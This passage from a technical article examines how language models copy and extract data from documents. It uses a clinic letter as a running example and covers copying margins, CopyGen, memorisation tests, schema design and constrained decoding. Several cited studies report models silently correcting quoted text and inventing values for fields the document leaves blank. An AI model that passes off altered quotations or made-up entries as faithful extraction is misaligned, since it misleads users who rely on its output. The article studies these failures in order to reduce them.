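Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model always selects the highest-scoring token, it copies correctly when the margin is positive and miscopies when it is negative. If it samples from the probabilities, the odds of it choosing the source token over its best rival are e^margin to 1. A margin of 9 gives odds of about 8,100 to 1, while a margin of 0.5 gives 1.6 to 1.

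The misspelt month in the clinic letter shows how a margin can become negative. Suppose someone asks the model to quote the sentence about ramipril exactly, and it has written as far as "17". The misspelling "Feburary" is rare, so the model splits it into three tokens, "Feb", "ur" and "ary", while "February" is a single token. The scores below are invented, and dividing them into two parts is a simplification.

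| Next token | Score from exact copying | Score from meaning and usual spelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feb" (start of "Feburary") | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| "February" | 0.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The source margin is 10.0 − 10.5 = −0.5. If no other token has a meaningful chance, softmax gives "February" 62% and "Feb" 38%. A model that always selects the highest score will correct the spelling every time. It then continues with the full stop and the next sentence, and nothing in the output shows that it changed a word. If a firmer instruction to copy exactly added 1 to the score of "Feb", the margin would be +0.5 and the model would keep the misspelling.

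This correction is harmless in a date field, where the value will be normalised anyway, but in a quotation it changes the wording, so a search for the quoted words will fail. What a model learned in training can override a document's facts as well as its spellings. If the letter gave the dose as 2.6 mg, the model might write 2.5 mg, which is much more common.

### Measured corrections

The best measurements of silent correction come from models that read images of pages. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a study from Amazon, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary web texts, printed the results clearly and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. One kind of alteration scrambled letters inside a word, as in "prbolem" for "problem".

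Lee and colleagues then examined the errors on the scrambled English words. olmOCR-2-7B had restored the original word in 58.6% of its errors, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.4% and Gemini-3-Flash in none. These are shares of each system's errors, so they do not measure how often it corrected a word overall. Two traditional text-recognition programs, which do not use a language model, never restored the original.

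One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, rewrote up to 10% of altered words with four to six letters and none with more than seven. It corrected a word only when its internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. This suggests that models are more likely to correct slight misspellings than severe ones. "Feburary" is longer than the words this model rewrote, but only two neighbouring letters are swapped.

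Models also correct errors inconsistently. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, a Qwen 3.6 model corrected "avejas" but kept the misspelling "permamentes". A user who sees that a model preserved one error therefore cannot assume it preserved the rest. Both studies used images, which a model can also misread, so their rates may not apply to typed text.

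### An experiment in exact copying

Zhang and colleagues measured exact copying from typed text in October 2026. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- **Contracts:** find several named clauses and return them in JSON, a standard format for structured data.
- **Articles:** return a passage from a scientific paper, such as a description of a procedure.
- **Code:** explain a block of Python briefly and then reproduce it.
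- **Random strings:** copy a long artificial security key.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from blank lines and some differences in spacing. The tests covered three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. For Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had large positive source margins, while the margins for errors clustered near zero.

The errors took two main forms, drift and overrun. In drift, the model replaces a token inside the passage because another token scores slightly higher than the source token. For example, when copying a random key, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied every token around it correctly. In an overrun, the model copies past the end of the requested passage because the next source token scores slightly higher than the token that would end the copy.

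A model can also stop too early. In one case, it had to return a full procedure for inserting genetic material into cells but stopped after the first sentence. The margin had dropped below zero at "Control", the first word of the next sentence. A low margin can therefore mean either that the passage has ended or that the model is about to make a mistake partway through.

Zhang and colleagues built a program called CopyGen to tell these cases apart. It works alongside a model without changing it and controls three decisions:

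1. **When to copy.** CopyGen considers copying once at least the last five tokens of the output match a stretch of the source. A small trained network then decides whether to start.
2. **How far to copy.** A second network proposes a length. On the articles, the median proposal for Qwen3-8B was 197 tokens.
3. **When to stop.** The language model scores each proposed token, and a third network adds a correction of up to 8 points in either direction to its margin. CopyGen outputs the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not positive. The median accepted length on the articles was 140 tokens.

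The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly. The figures for the small models are averages over the three.

| Task | Small models | Small models with CopyGen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 56.0 |
| Articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 77.2 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Random strings | 54.5 | 88.4 | 99.2 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 82.5 |

Two simpler rules did not work. One allowed the model to write only tokens that continued some stretch of the source. It scored 0% on contracts, because JSON needs field names and punctuation that the contract does not contain, and its overall average was no better than the models' average without it. The other automatically copied the longest matching stretch and averaged 26.3%. Neither rule can determine where the requested passage begins and ends.

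Adding a fixed amount to every margin also achieved little. Adding 1 raised Qwen3-8B's average on contracts, articles and code from 58.0% to 59.5%. The source token's margin must rise to prevent drift and fall to prevent an overrun, yet both errors occur when it is near zero. The trained correction raised the average to 72.9% because it also uses the model's internal state, which carries information about the context.

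### Copying errors or selection errors

Copying is only part of the contract task. The model also has to find several clauses, include their headings, keep the line breaks and put everything in valid JSON, and one mistake in any of these fails the whole answer. The low scores on contracts therefore don't show on their own that models cannot copy legal text.

Fine-tuning helps to separate the skills. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples of each task, including 658 contract examples.

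| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, contracts | 5.7 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, random strings | 53.6 | 56.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, contracts | 16.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random strings | 67.2 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| Ministral-8B, contracts | 19.2 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Ministral-8B, random strings | 42.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

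Copying a random string requires almost no selection because the model has to return all of it. Fine-tuning barely improved Qwen3-4B on this task but raised its contract score from 6% to 90%, so most of its contract failures were probably mistakes in choosing or formatting the clauses. CopyGen then barely raised the contract score but raised the random-string score by 34 points, as one would expect if copying was the remaining difficulty with random strings. The results for the other two models are less informative because fine-tuning greatly improved them on both tasks.

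DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the random strings exactly but only 56.0% of the contract answers. It also failed on the repetitive strings in the study by Wen and colleagues, so its success with random strings does not mean that it can copy everything.

In another test, CopyGen was trained on two of the document tasks and evaluated on the third. For Qwen3-8B, training without contracts left the contract score at 16.3%, while training without articles still raised the article score from 77.2% to 85.5%. Whatever CopyGen learned about copying carried over to articles but did not solve the problems specific to contracts.

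Some reference answers are also imperfect copies. In one published example, the reference answer omits the citation "[33]" that appears in the article, so a model that copied the article exactly would fail. In a reference answer for a contract, a sentence is interrupted by "201380721_5", apparently a document code from the foot of a page. Fine-tuning can teach a model such quirks, which would raise its score without making it more faithful. The contract scores therefore do not show how often models alter the words of a clause, but studies of legal extraction measure this directly.

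### Long lists of numbers

Length creates a different difficulty. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026), Haque, Gupta and colleagues asked 11 open models to copy 100, 300 or 500 numbers into Python code. Each number had 28 digits, and nothing in the surrounding text could help a model guess them. The models tested, such as gpt-oss:120b and Llama 3.3 70B, are well behind the best current models.

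| Numbers in the list | Runs with every number correct | Average share of numbers found | Runs with no number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.3% | 63.5% | not reported |
| 300 | 0% | 15.7% | 45.2% |
| 500 | 0% | 7.1% | 56.5% |

Independent errors cannot explain this collapse. The smaller gpt-oss:20b reproduced 99.85% of the numbers in lists of 100. If it had kept that accuracy for each number, it would have copied about 64% of the 300-number lists perfectly (0.9985³⁰⁰), but it copied none of them perfectly.

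Haque and colleagues suggest that models lose track of which numbers they have already written. An output limit could also explain many of the failures, because 500 numbers contain 14,000 digits. The best run on the longest lists stopped at 271 numbers. Haque and colleagues did not analyse the raw outputs, so they could not tell which of these caused a failure. Their program also counted a rounded number as missing. The results are a good reason to check that a long extracted list is complete, but they are weak evidence about how accurately models copy.

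### Sentences joined into one quotation

A model can copy every word correctly and still produce a false quotation. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) describes a project on US Congress speeches in which GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speech about police officers who died after the attack on the Capitol. It returned three genuine sentences but skipped two between the second and the third. McCammon puts the model's completion rate on the task at above 90% but gives only this example, so how often the error occurs is unclear.

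The omission changed the meaning of the last sentence, which begins "That is not happening". In the speech, "that" refers to a small gesture, such as a plaque in the officers' honour, which the speaker mentions in the sentence just before. In GPT-5's version, it refers to recognition by the people the officers rescued. A program that searched for each sentence separately would find all three, and only a search for the whole quotation would reveal the omission.

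## Why a model answers from memory or fills in a blank field

Some unfaithful values aren't copying errors, because the model never took them from the document. Sometimes the model writes a competing fact it learned in training. In terms of the source margin, the well-learned token scores higher than the one in the document. In other cases, the form has a field for something the document doesn't mention. If a letter doesn't mention allergies, for example, it contains no token to copy, but the model still has to write something after "allergies".

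### The substitution test

Researchers test whether a model answers from memory, meaning what it retains from training, by changing a fact in a passage and checking which version the model returns. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established this method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage, usually with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. If the model is then asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, "Taiwan" is the faithful answer and "Germany" comes from memory.

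Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and then calculated a memorisation ratio:

> memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model returns "Germany" 20 times, "Taiwan" 60 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25%. The formula ignores the other 20 answers, so a low ratio doesn't mean the model extracted the answer correctly from the passage.

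The main model was a generative T5 reader fine-tuned on NaturalQuestions. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Most of what looked like general knowledge overriding the passage was therefore recall of the fine-tuning examples. On the familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

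A span selector, which can only choose words from the passage, hardly ever returned the memorised answer. But it chose another wrong span at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on a set of news questions, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before the substitution. The substitution may have caused some of these errors by damaging the passages. Human graders could find the substituted answer in 82% of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91% for the originals.

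Longpre and colleagues also found that T5 relied more on memory when its fine-tuning passages often lacked the answer. Such examples teach a model to answer without using the passage. Adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers, and accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7 points. Reliance on memory therefore depends partly on training, which is one reason not to apply the 2021 figures to current models.

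### Why later studies disagree

Some later studies found that models stick to what they learned in training, and others found that they readily follow the text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, attribute much of the disagreement to the task. They tested five small open models and GPT-5.2. They first asked each model the same question in several wordings to establish which of two answers it had learned. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One question was what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living. If a model had learned that they fish, a plausible contradiction was a passage in which they work in computing, medicine and trade.

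In the copying task, the model had to return the sentence that answered the question. In the reading task, it had to choose one of four answers using only the passage. The table gives F1 for copying and the percentage of correct choices for reading.

| Model | Copying: agrees | Copying: plausible conflict | Copying: implausible conflict | Reading: agrees | Reading: plausible conflict | Reading: implausible conflict |
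|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory barely affected copying. Implausible passages even raised copying scores, perhaps because the sentence to copy stood out more. Reading scores fell in every model, including GPT-5.2, which lost about 31 points when the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way.

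GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. When Sun and colleagues told it to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed and 33.7% with one that plausibly disagreed. So the model has no fixed preference for either source, and telling it to use only one doesn't fully work, whichever one it is told to use.

The copying result is encouraging for extraction, but it is weaker than it looks because fewer than 2% of the copied answers matched a reference exactly in any condition. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on partial matches, and a model that copied a long sentence but changed one number would lose very little of its score. The reading results also have problems, since OLMo2-13B scored about as well as random guessing even without a conflict. In a separate experiment with different instructions, Mistral-7B did better on contradictory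 passages (about 58%) than on those that agreed (45%), the opposite of its result in the table.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that small changes in the prompt can have very large effects. They gave 31 open models false statements, each followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and had up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't represent the strongest current systems. The main test used 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries.

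Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, as in the 2021 study, but the rate also depended on the type of fact. On average, models returned the memorised answer for 58% of the questions about a country's official language and 7% of those about a company's headquarters. The rate can also be low because a model never memorised the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, had memorised none of the book authors in the test.

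Other patterns held in only some model families. 17 of the 31 models answered from memory more often for countries that people write about frequently, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such effect. Post-training, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reduced memorised answers by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 but increased them by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3.

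Wording had the largest effect. Replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers by 95 points, though the paper's abstract puts the largest effect at 80. Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement 29% of the time when the question came immediately afterwards, and 93% when about 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells separated the two. In some other models, the same kind of filler made memorised answers more common. Only a fluent passage elaborating on the false claim made every model follow the text more often, by a median of 19 points.

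A single percentage for how often a model "ignores its context" therefore means little without the exact prompt. The effect of a fluent passage is the most relevant of these results for extraction, because real documents usually surround a fact with related detail.

### Attention heads that change roles

Induction heads help a model copy from its input, so researchers have looked for other heads that supply memorised facts. Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some heads promote the answer in the text and others promote the memorised one. Sun and colleagues write that Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed in 2024 to disable or alter the heads responsible for a conflict between the two. If each head had a fixed function, a developer could switch off the "memory heads" whenever a model was extracting data.

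However, Li, Chen and Tong (2025), as summarised by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that a small change in how strongly the prompt contradicts the model's memory can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse. A head that promotes "London" in one prompt may promote "Warsaw" in another. They also found that the effects of altering individual heads do not necessarily add up, so testing heads one at a time cannot predict the effect of disabling several together.

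One plausible reason is that an attention head moves information between tokens regardless of its source. By the time a head draws on the token "Poland", earlier layers may have added both the capital stored in training and the one stated in the prompt. What the head passes on would then depend on which is stronger.

Fouilhé and colleagues also examined where in the network the scores of the two answers diverge. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into token scores, then compared the score of the memorised capital with that of the capital in the prompt. In every family, a clear gap appeared only in the second half of the network. This shows where the preference becomes visible, but doesn't identify a component that a developer could safely remove.

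### From question answering to extraction

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of plain extraction in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and prepared 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article gave 14 casualties (9 injured and 5 dead), the new numbers still had to add up. An AI agent drafted the material, and fifteen people checked it and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

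Unlike the capital-city test, this design mostly removes familiar facts instead of contradicting them, since a model has nothing stored about an invented person. The test covered nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy, with 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. That 3.4-point drop raised its error rate by about 79%, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

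Some questions only required finding a value stated in the article. When replacing the entities changed the answer to such a question, accuracy fell for all nine models. The drop was statistically significant for six of them, ranging from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop of 3.1 points could be due to chance.

Direct recall explains almost none of this loss. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer about a fictitious article matched the fact in the real one. These matches made up at most 1% of each model's errors, or about one answer, on questions that only required finding a value, and between 1% and 3.2% on questions that required reasoning. Familiar names seem to help a model find or process the right information, but without them it rarely gives the real article's answer instead. The experiment doesn't show what causes the other errors.

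Private documents resemble the fictitious articles more than the real ones. A model has almost certainly never seen Ms Okafor's blood pressure, so it has no memorised reading to give instead of 148/92. But results on well-known companies and people will probably overstate accuracy on private letters and contracts. More reasoning may not close the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest.

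Artificial tests also exaggerate how often the supplied text conflicts with a model's knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reviews experiments that paired real claims with retrieved evidence. The evidence rarely contradicted what the models knew, and the models rejected it less often than artificial datasets had suggested. The task was checking claims, so the result may not hold for every kind of document.

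The remaining risk is in fields where the document differs from something widely known or very common. A company may have moved its headquarters last month, or a doctor may have prescribed an unusual dose for a good reason. These differences are rare, so errors on them hardly affect average accuracy, but they are often the reason for reading the document. An evaluation can test for these errors by changing a few values in sample documents, as in the substitution test, and running the real extraction request.

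### When the document has no answer

A model asked to extract allergies from a letter is likely to give an answer even if the letter doesn't mention them. It has to write something after the field name, and in the medical texts it learned from, an entry nearly always follows a heading such as "Allergies", because writers with nothing to report tend to leave the heading out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives null a probability of 40%, "No known allergies" 35% and the names of various drugs 25% in total. If it always selects the most likely answer, it correctly returns null. If the schema does not permit null and the system blocks it, the remaining probabilities are rescaled to total 100%. "No known allergies" rises to 58% (35 ÷ 60) and becomes the answer, although the letter and the model are the same.

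Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, measured this kind of error in Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents. Four of the five researchers work at the company Legalhub. The team wanted to find the percentage of disability each ruling assigned to the injured person and the compensation it awarded. Because rulings are long, a search program first selected short segments, and a language model then extracted the values from them.

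This arrangement can itself create a blank when the program asks the language model for a value that is in the ruling but not in the segment it selected. Vargas and colleagues found that the program selected a segment with the right information in only 81% to 83% of the cases they checked, depending on the search model. When they replaced perfectly chosen segments with the program's own selection, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell by 19.4 points. They traced much of the loss to values the model had invented.

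They then tested the models only on segments that lacked the requested values. LLaMA-2 7B did very poorly, but fine-tuning on labelled rulings improved its result by 47.78 points. The much larger LLaMA-2 70B invented few values even before fine-tuning, and gained 7.78 points. These gains match 43 and 7 items out of 90, so the test may have contained only about 90 items. The test segments also came from the same collection of rulings as the training examples, so the improvement could be smaller on other documents.

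The two models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The experiment is still evidence about the cause, because a model with a fixed inability to recognise missing information would not have improved so much after fine-tuning on at most about 1,100 examples. The 70B model's good result before fine-tuning also suggests that better understanding of instructions and text removes much of the problem without special training.

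Reducing invented values may increase omissions. Across the whole process, the fine-tuned models had lower recall than accuracy, and Vargas and colleagues concluded that the models had become more conservative about giving a value.

Direct measurements on recent models are scarce. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from *MemoReason*, which includes questions that the accompanying article doesn't answer and that the model should therefore decline. On simple questions of this kind, switching from real to fictitious articles changed the nine models' accuracy by between −2.4 and +2.9 points. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more likely to answer when they should decline if the topic is real, because their memory contains something that would fill the gap, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Because these figures compare two versions of the same article, they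 do not show how often a model fills a blank field.

If the hint is right, the two causes can combine. When a form asks for a famous company's founding date and the document omits it, the blank field makes the model more likely to answer, and the model can supply a date from memory.

### Whether training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fill gaps because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. It compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from leaving a blank. Guessing never scores worse than a blank, so a model tuned to score well on such tests will learn to guess.

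Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering with 95% confidence earns 0.5 points on average, while answering with 80% confidence loses 1 point.

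A separate part of their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It links generating answers to the simpler job of judging whether an answer is valid:

> error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − correction terms

The correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays show how the bound works. No pattern connects a name with a date, so a model that never learned someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

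That reasoning doesn't apply to most extraction. The letter contains the evidence for Ms Okafor's dose, so a capable model can tell that "2.5 mg" is valid and "25 mg" is not, even though it learned nothing about her in training. Its error rate when judging could be close to zero, in which case the formula would allow an error rate close to zero when generating.

Kalai and colleagues also give an example closer to extraction, in which the prompt contained all the evidence. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error to a model poorly suited to the task, and a user could not fix it by supplying more information.

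The exam argument applies better, but a null in a form differs from "I don't know" because it is a claim about the document that can be right or wrong. An exam that includes blank fields and marks null as correct for them rewards models for recognising them, even if it gives no credit for expressing doubt. The incentive to guess appears when the training and test material has no blank fields, or when the grader skips them. Kalai and colleagues surveyed general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so their count does not show how common this incentive is in extraction.

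Some extraction benchmarks already give credit for correct nulls. A second benchmark named *ExtractBench*, published in July 2026, counts a correct null as correct and an invented value as an error in both precision (the share of returned values that are right) and recall (the share of expected values that the system found). For the letter that doesn't mention allergies, this scoring removes the reward for guessing. A model that assigns 80% probability to null and 20% to "No known allergies" does best by returning null.

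The same rules still reward a guess when a document shows that a value exists but the value is illegible. For example, a scanned letter may record a drug allergy with the name of the drug too blurred to read. The model might assign a 30% probability to "penicillin", spread 65% over other drugs and leave 5% for a blank field. If the answer key has a drug, a null scores the same as the wrong drug, so "penicillin" has the best expected score even though it has a 70% chance of being wrong. A heavier penalty for wrong values or a separate entry for "present but unreadable" would change that.

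*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from grading against an answer key to reward models, which are programs that learn from human preferences to score a model's responses during training. People often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one, so a reward model can score a plausible made-up answer above "I don't know". The same could happen with forms, where a completed entry looks more helpful than null, but neither work tests this. In the LLaMA results, fine-tuning changed how often a model filled blanks, which is compatible with the incentive argument, but the results would look the same if the original model had seen few examples of the task.

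## Writing the extraction request: schemas, blank values and quotations

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they write the schema it fills in. The schema determines whether the model can answer null, and clear field descriptions help the model tell similar values apart. The schema can also require a quotation for each value, so that a reader can trace the value back to the document.

### A schema for the clinic letter

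The model usually receives the schema along with the document, so field names and descriptions act as instructions. A field called "drug" would be a poor start for the clinic letter, which names two drugs. "Date" would be no better, because the letter gives both the date of the visit and the date Ms Okafor started ramipril. A good description names the value to leave out as well as the one to extract:

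- **Current drug:** a drug that the patient takes after this visit. Leave out any drug that the patient has stopped.
- **Dose:** the amount, unit and frequency of the current drug, not of a stopped one.
- **Start date:** the day the patient began the current drug, not the day of the visit, as YYYY-MM-DD.
- **Blood pressure:** the reading from this visit, not an earlier reading or a target.
- **Stopped drug:** a drug that the patient used to take and no longer takes.

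Allergies need two fields. The first is a status with three permitted labels: "allergy recorded", "no known allergies" and "not stated". The second holds the allergen's name and stays null unless the status is "allergy recorded". For scanned letters, a fourth label, "unreadable", would cover illegible entries. Every other field should also accept null, with null defined in its description as meaning that the letter doesn't give the value.

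OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, recommends using clear names and descriptions and testing to find the structure that works best. A developer can run the schema on sample letters, look at the mistakes and rewrite the descriptions that caused them. *PARSE* (2025) automates this revision. It prompts a language model with the schema and scored examples, and asks for a new schema that prevents the failures but still works on the examples that succeeded.

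### A quotation beside each value

The normalised date 2026-02-17 does not appear in the letter, so a search for it finds nothing. A verbatim quotation beside the value gives a program something to search for:

```json
"start_date": {
  "quotations": [
    {"text": "on 17 Feburary", "occurrence": 1},
    {"text": "Clinic visit 3 March 2026", "occurrence": 1}
  ],
  "value": "2026-02-17"
}
```

The entry has room for several quotations because the year depends on the date of the visit. The quotations come before the value because a model writes each token in the light of those before it, so it can draw on the quotations when it writes the value. If the value came first, the model may only choose a passage that suits it. This argument is based on how generation works, not on a measured comparison. According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude's version of the feature,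 Claude writes required fields before optional ones, so the quotations and the value should both be required to keep this order.

The simplest way to allow blanks is to make each entry either null or complete, which rules out a value without a quotation. This also helps keep a request within Anthropic's limit of 16 fields that accept more than one type, since every nullable field counts. For six entries, making the value, the quotation and the occurrence number separately nullable would use 18 such fields, while making each whole entry nullable uses six.

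### Why code should compute the positions

Software that highlights a quotation needs its position in the document. In the clinic letter, "ramipril" occupies characters 58 to 65. A program finds that position by searching for the word, but a model processes tokens and has no direct count of the characters in them. In the SNOMED CT study, models scored lowest when they had to supply positions, and models showed the same weakness in a direct comparison.

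Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, asked four open models to mark names in 13 languages. When Llama-3.3-70B gave the character positions of each name, it scored an F1 of 27.7. When it quoted each name and a program looked up the position, it scored 81.7. Printing a character count before every word of the input raised the score for positions to 70.0. Putting tags around the names scored slightly higher than quoting, at 82.8, but requires the model to copy out the whole text.

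A quotation can match in more than one place. If the letter listed ramipril 2.5 mg daily and then bisoprolol 5 mg daily, the quotation "5 mg daily" would match twice, because "2.5 mg daily" ends with the same characters. A program looking for the bisoprolol dose would highlight part of the ramipril dose if it took the first match. An occurrence number specifies which match to use. The program then finds the start of that match and adds the length of the quotation to get the end.

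In an artificial test with many repeated phrases, occurrence numbers raised Llama's score from 48.5 to 86.5. They made no clear difference for names, which rarely repeat within a short text. The model still has to count, and in the bisoprolol example it might count doses instead of character matches and answer 1 instead of 2. A longer quotation, such as "Bisoprolol 5 mg daily", is safer because it occurs only once and shows which drug the dose belongs to.

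### How constrained decoding works

A model that receives a schema only as an instruction can still break it. Constrained decoding prevents this by turning the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. At each step, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output and masks the others by setting their probability to zero. For example, after the field name "allergy status", the model can write only one of the permitted labels.

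Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a permitted token as

> P(token with the mask) = P(token without the mask) ÷ Z

where Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens at that step. Suppose the dose field accepts only a number of milligrams. Treating each possible entry as one choice, the model gives 2.5 a probability of 80%, 25 a probability of 5%, and text such as "2.5 mg" the remaining 15%. The grammar blocks the text, so Z is 85%. The right answer rises to 94.1%, but the wrong one also rises, to 5.9%. The odds between them stay at 16 to 1.

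Under the formula, the new probability of a whole answer is its original probability divided by the Z of every step. No Z exceeds 1, so masking cannot make a permitted answer less likely. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constraints do no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer. If the letter leaves a field blank and the schema forbids null, the grammar does not permit the correct answer, and its probability drops to zero.

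Their experiments support the proof, but none involved extraction, where the document matters more and schemas are often far larger. In one task, open models had to join the last letters of four names. A grammar that allowed only four-letter answers raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on this task from 86.8% to 89.9%. The other tasks were mathematics problems and a longer version of the letter puzzle.

A grammar can stop a model from putting text in a number field or inventing a label. But the grammar is built only from the schema, so it can't reject a label the field permits, such as "no known allergies", when the letter doesn't support it.

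A provider's grammar may also enforce only part of the schema. Anthropic's does not enforce minimum and maximum values, so the company's software usually moves them into the field descriptions, and some versions check the response afterwards. The capitalisation of labels can vary. Outputs from either company can be incomplete if the model reaches its token limit, and can break the schema if the model refuses the request.

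Constrained decoding can make quotations match the source document, as in LogitMatch, a method by Semin and colleagues. When the model starts a quotation, LogitMatch permits only tokens that occur in the source. After that, it permits only the text that comes next in the source or a closing quotation mark. One source had "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen. Llama kept the spaces under this constraint, but without it wrote "Saint-Gaudens", which a search of the source would miss. LogitMatch doesn't restrict field names or punctuation, whereas the simple copying rule that failed in the CopyGen study did.

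The guarantee does not cover whether the model chooses the right passage. With LogitMatch, Llama's F1 on names fell from 81.7 to 79.8, although Mistral Small 3 improved from 15.5 to 23.0 at finding grammatical errors. The method also needs control over the model's token scores, so it suits models that users run themselves.

### Required fields without a null option

Models already tend to fill blanks, and a form that forbids null gives them no way to mark information as missing. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured the effect by asking the same unanswerable question with three answer formats. The model saw a social media post with counts of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and had to describe how people had reacted. It answered in prose, in a form that accepted null or "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a value in every field. The table gives the percentage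 of responses that contained an invented reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way to decline | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100 | 92–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest result because it answered honestly in the first two formats. Opus and Haiku scored well on the last form mainly because they returned an explanation instead of the form. This would stop an automated system but would not put false data into it. Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer people's feelings made no difference when the form still required a value, though Usman tried this only ten times per model.

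A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 tickets, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a list of labels. It invented complaints in three tickets but never a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead. A text field allows such a remark, so a closed list without a "not stated" option is riskier. When a transcript was provided, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

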